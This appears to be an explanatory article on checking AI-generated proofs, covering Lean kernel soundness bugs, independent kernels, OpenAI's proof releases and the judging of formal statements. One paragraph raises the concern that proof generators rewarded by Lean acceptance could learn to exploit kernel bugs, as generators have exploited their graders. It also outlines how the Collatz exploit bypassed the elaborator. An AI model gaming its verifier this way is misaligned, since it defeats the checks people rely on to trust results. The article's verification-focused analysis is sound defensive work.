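The tool Comparator helps with the first and third questions. According to the setup instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a file with the intended statement, a second file with the solution, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks the solution against the intended statement and can also run a second kernel. If a person writes the first file and the generator can edit only the second, the generator can't pass by weakening the theorem, but the person must still state the theorem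 correctly.

Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. Under the newest release of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on a standard axiom that the site's pages had not listed. In one example, the extra axiom came from a change in Lean's own library and did not alter the theorem's meaning. More seriously, 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved, which extra kernels would not have caught. The site has since corrected those statements. This is a small collection from a little-known site.

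### When the kernel was wrong

The fourth question guards against mistakes in the kernel itself. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The supposed disproof contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a bug.

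In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the fault to inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. When one such type appeared nested inside another, the kernel generated an auxiliary type to handle it, but lost some parameters in the process and so never checked the expressions in those positions. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

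Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug, because the elaborator would have caught the invalid expression first. Triggering it required sending the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested removing the ability to do this, but de Moura disagrees because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own.

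A second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently in another programming language, and it did check the positions that Lean's kernel skipped. But the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which let through the invalid expression in Kumar's file. The developers had already fixed that bug, but a reader who used the old version could apparently have answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions about a false theorem. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of its design. Like Kohli's panel of language models, several checkers provide less protection if they share mistakes.

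*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) questions whether second kernels are worth the trouble. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to have it break down too. Isabelle protects theorems with a restricted data type, which other code can create only through the rules of inference, so it doesn't need to store complete proofs for a second program to check. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

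De Moura's account, published two days later, contains some contrary evidence. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further programming mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them, which shows that the two kernels' mistakes are at least partly independent. Getting both kernels to accept a false theorem took two separate bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda. The further mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs that anyone had relied on, so they don't show how often a second kernel helps in ordinary use.

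#### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers have since added stronger protection. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a single command that rechecks a proof with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, heavily supervised by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

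The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that every accepted theorem is true of some structure. `False` is true of no structure, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent. The guarantee covers con-leche's code but not the software that turns it into a running program. To reduce the risk from errors in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, the language of nanoda, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The guarantee is also somewhat circular, since the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. An undetected bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a flawed proof, but only if the bug affected that particular proof.

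The bugs in both kernels were programming mistakes, not flaws in Lean's logic. Hales thinks a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner should give mathematicians some reassurance about the logic itself. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version of type theory would therefore lead to a contradiction in the extended set theory.

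If a generator's reward depends on whether Lean accepts its proofs, it might learn to look for bugs in Lean's kernel, as other generators have learned to exploit the programs that grade them. Breitner (2026) considers this a theoretical concern so far, reporting in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

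Proof size may become a bigger obstacle than soundness. Con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But one recent proof has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of passing proofs to outside kernels does not scale to projects of that size.

### Models as referees

A critic can review an ordinary written proof without a translation into Lean, and it can also flag unclear arguments. But its verdict is only an estimate. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was much worse at finding the first error in a proof than at judging whether the whole proof was correct.

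Research problems are harder to grade because few people know the answers. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research-level problems whose proofs mathematicians had found but not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten. Staff passed proofs back and forth between this model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. They also suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clearer versions after experts commented, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

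OpenAI released its answers on 14 February. Six days later, after feedback from experts, it judged that at least five of them had a high chance of being correct. It had thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several other answers were still under review.

The wrong answer to problem 2 shows that a proof could pass OpenAI's process and still be wrong. It doesn't give an error rate for ChatGPT as a critic, because OpenAI doesn't report what ChatGPT concluded about each answer. People and models both took part in the checking, and there was no comparison with answers written without ChatGPT's help. A useful experiment would record the critic's verdict on every attempt, including those nobody submitted, before experts graded them.

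### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

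OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports from the company's change log that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

A formal proof would have had to avoid the faulty step, since a wrong sign that breaks an argument also breaks its formal version. The number of withdrawals adds almost no further evidence that Lean prevented errors, because there was only one underlying mistake. If that mistake had been equally likely to occur in any of the manuscripts, it had a 55% chance of occurring in one without Lean code. Even three unrelated errors would all have occurred in manuscripts without Lean code about one time in six.

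The two groups probably also differ in subject. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerns the algebraicity of Weil classes, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in algebraic geometry. Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions needed to state that conjecture. According to Buzzard, a recent attempt to state it in Lean depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. Results in such areas are harder to formalise whether or not they are correct. A proof may lack a Lean version because the model found a gap when it tried to formalise it, because nobody had tried, or because the work was unfinished. OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions as it obtained them.

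Readers haven't examined all the manuscripts equally either. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say the write-ups can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations, and they invite volunteers to improve them. An error in an obscure manuscript could go unnoticed for a long time. The Lean code has also received uneven attention. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the manuscripts nobody had yet answered all four of his questions, although he had no particular reason to expect failures.

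The first question matters because, by Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. He also stresses that OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem, and suspects that it published the collection while some formalisation was still in progress.

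About 250 results remain. If the code states the right theorem and passes the other three tests, that theorem is proved, even if the accompanying paper contains mistakes. The roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code need another kind of check, and a critic could help decide which ones people should read first. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of them are wrong and that a critic flags 18 of those along with 38 of the 380 correct ones. Mathematicians would then have 56 manuscripts to read closely instead of 400, and two wrong ones would remain among the 344 that the critic accepted. A real critic might catch fewer of the wrong ones, because strong generators tend to make more convincing mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found.

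### Judging whether the statement is the right one

After a proof passes the kernels, someone must still judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, so a person or a fallible critic has to make that judgment.

Some formal statements take much more work to check than others. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but its final statement takes only a few and uses nothing beyond ordinary arithmetic. A mathematician who knows Lean can check that statement in a minute or two. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement is far harder to check. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600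 of which contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

He argues that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof could not have succeeded. But the proof could succeed even if a definition was too broad and added groups that don't belong, because the list would still cover every group it should. It would therefore help to also prove some known facts about each definition, such as the number of elements in each sporadic group.

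Critics can help compare a formal text with its written source. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's Fermat proof with the papers it was based on. One agent reported where the statements matched and differed. A second agent checked the report against the paper and the code, and looked for anything the first had missed. The published comparisons include corrections from this second pass, so the first agent's reports were not reliable enough to use alone.

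Asher found that the formal proof follows the broad strategy of the original, but some of its intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers. Some apply only to Frey curves, which the argument builds from a supposed solution to Fermat's equation, and others use different definitions. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

As with Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the differences don't weaken the final theorem, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result, here for other curves. Each comparison identifies a numbered result in a paper and the corresponding Lean code, so a person can check the two directly.
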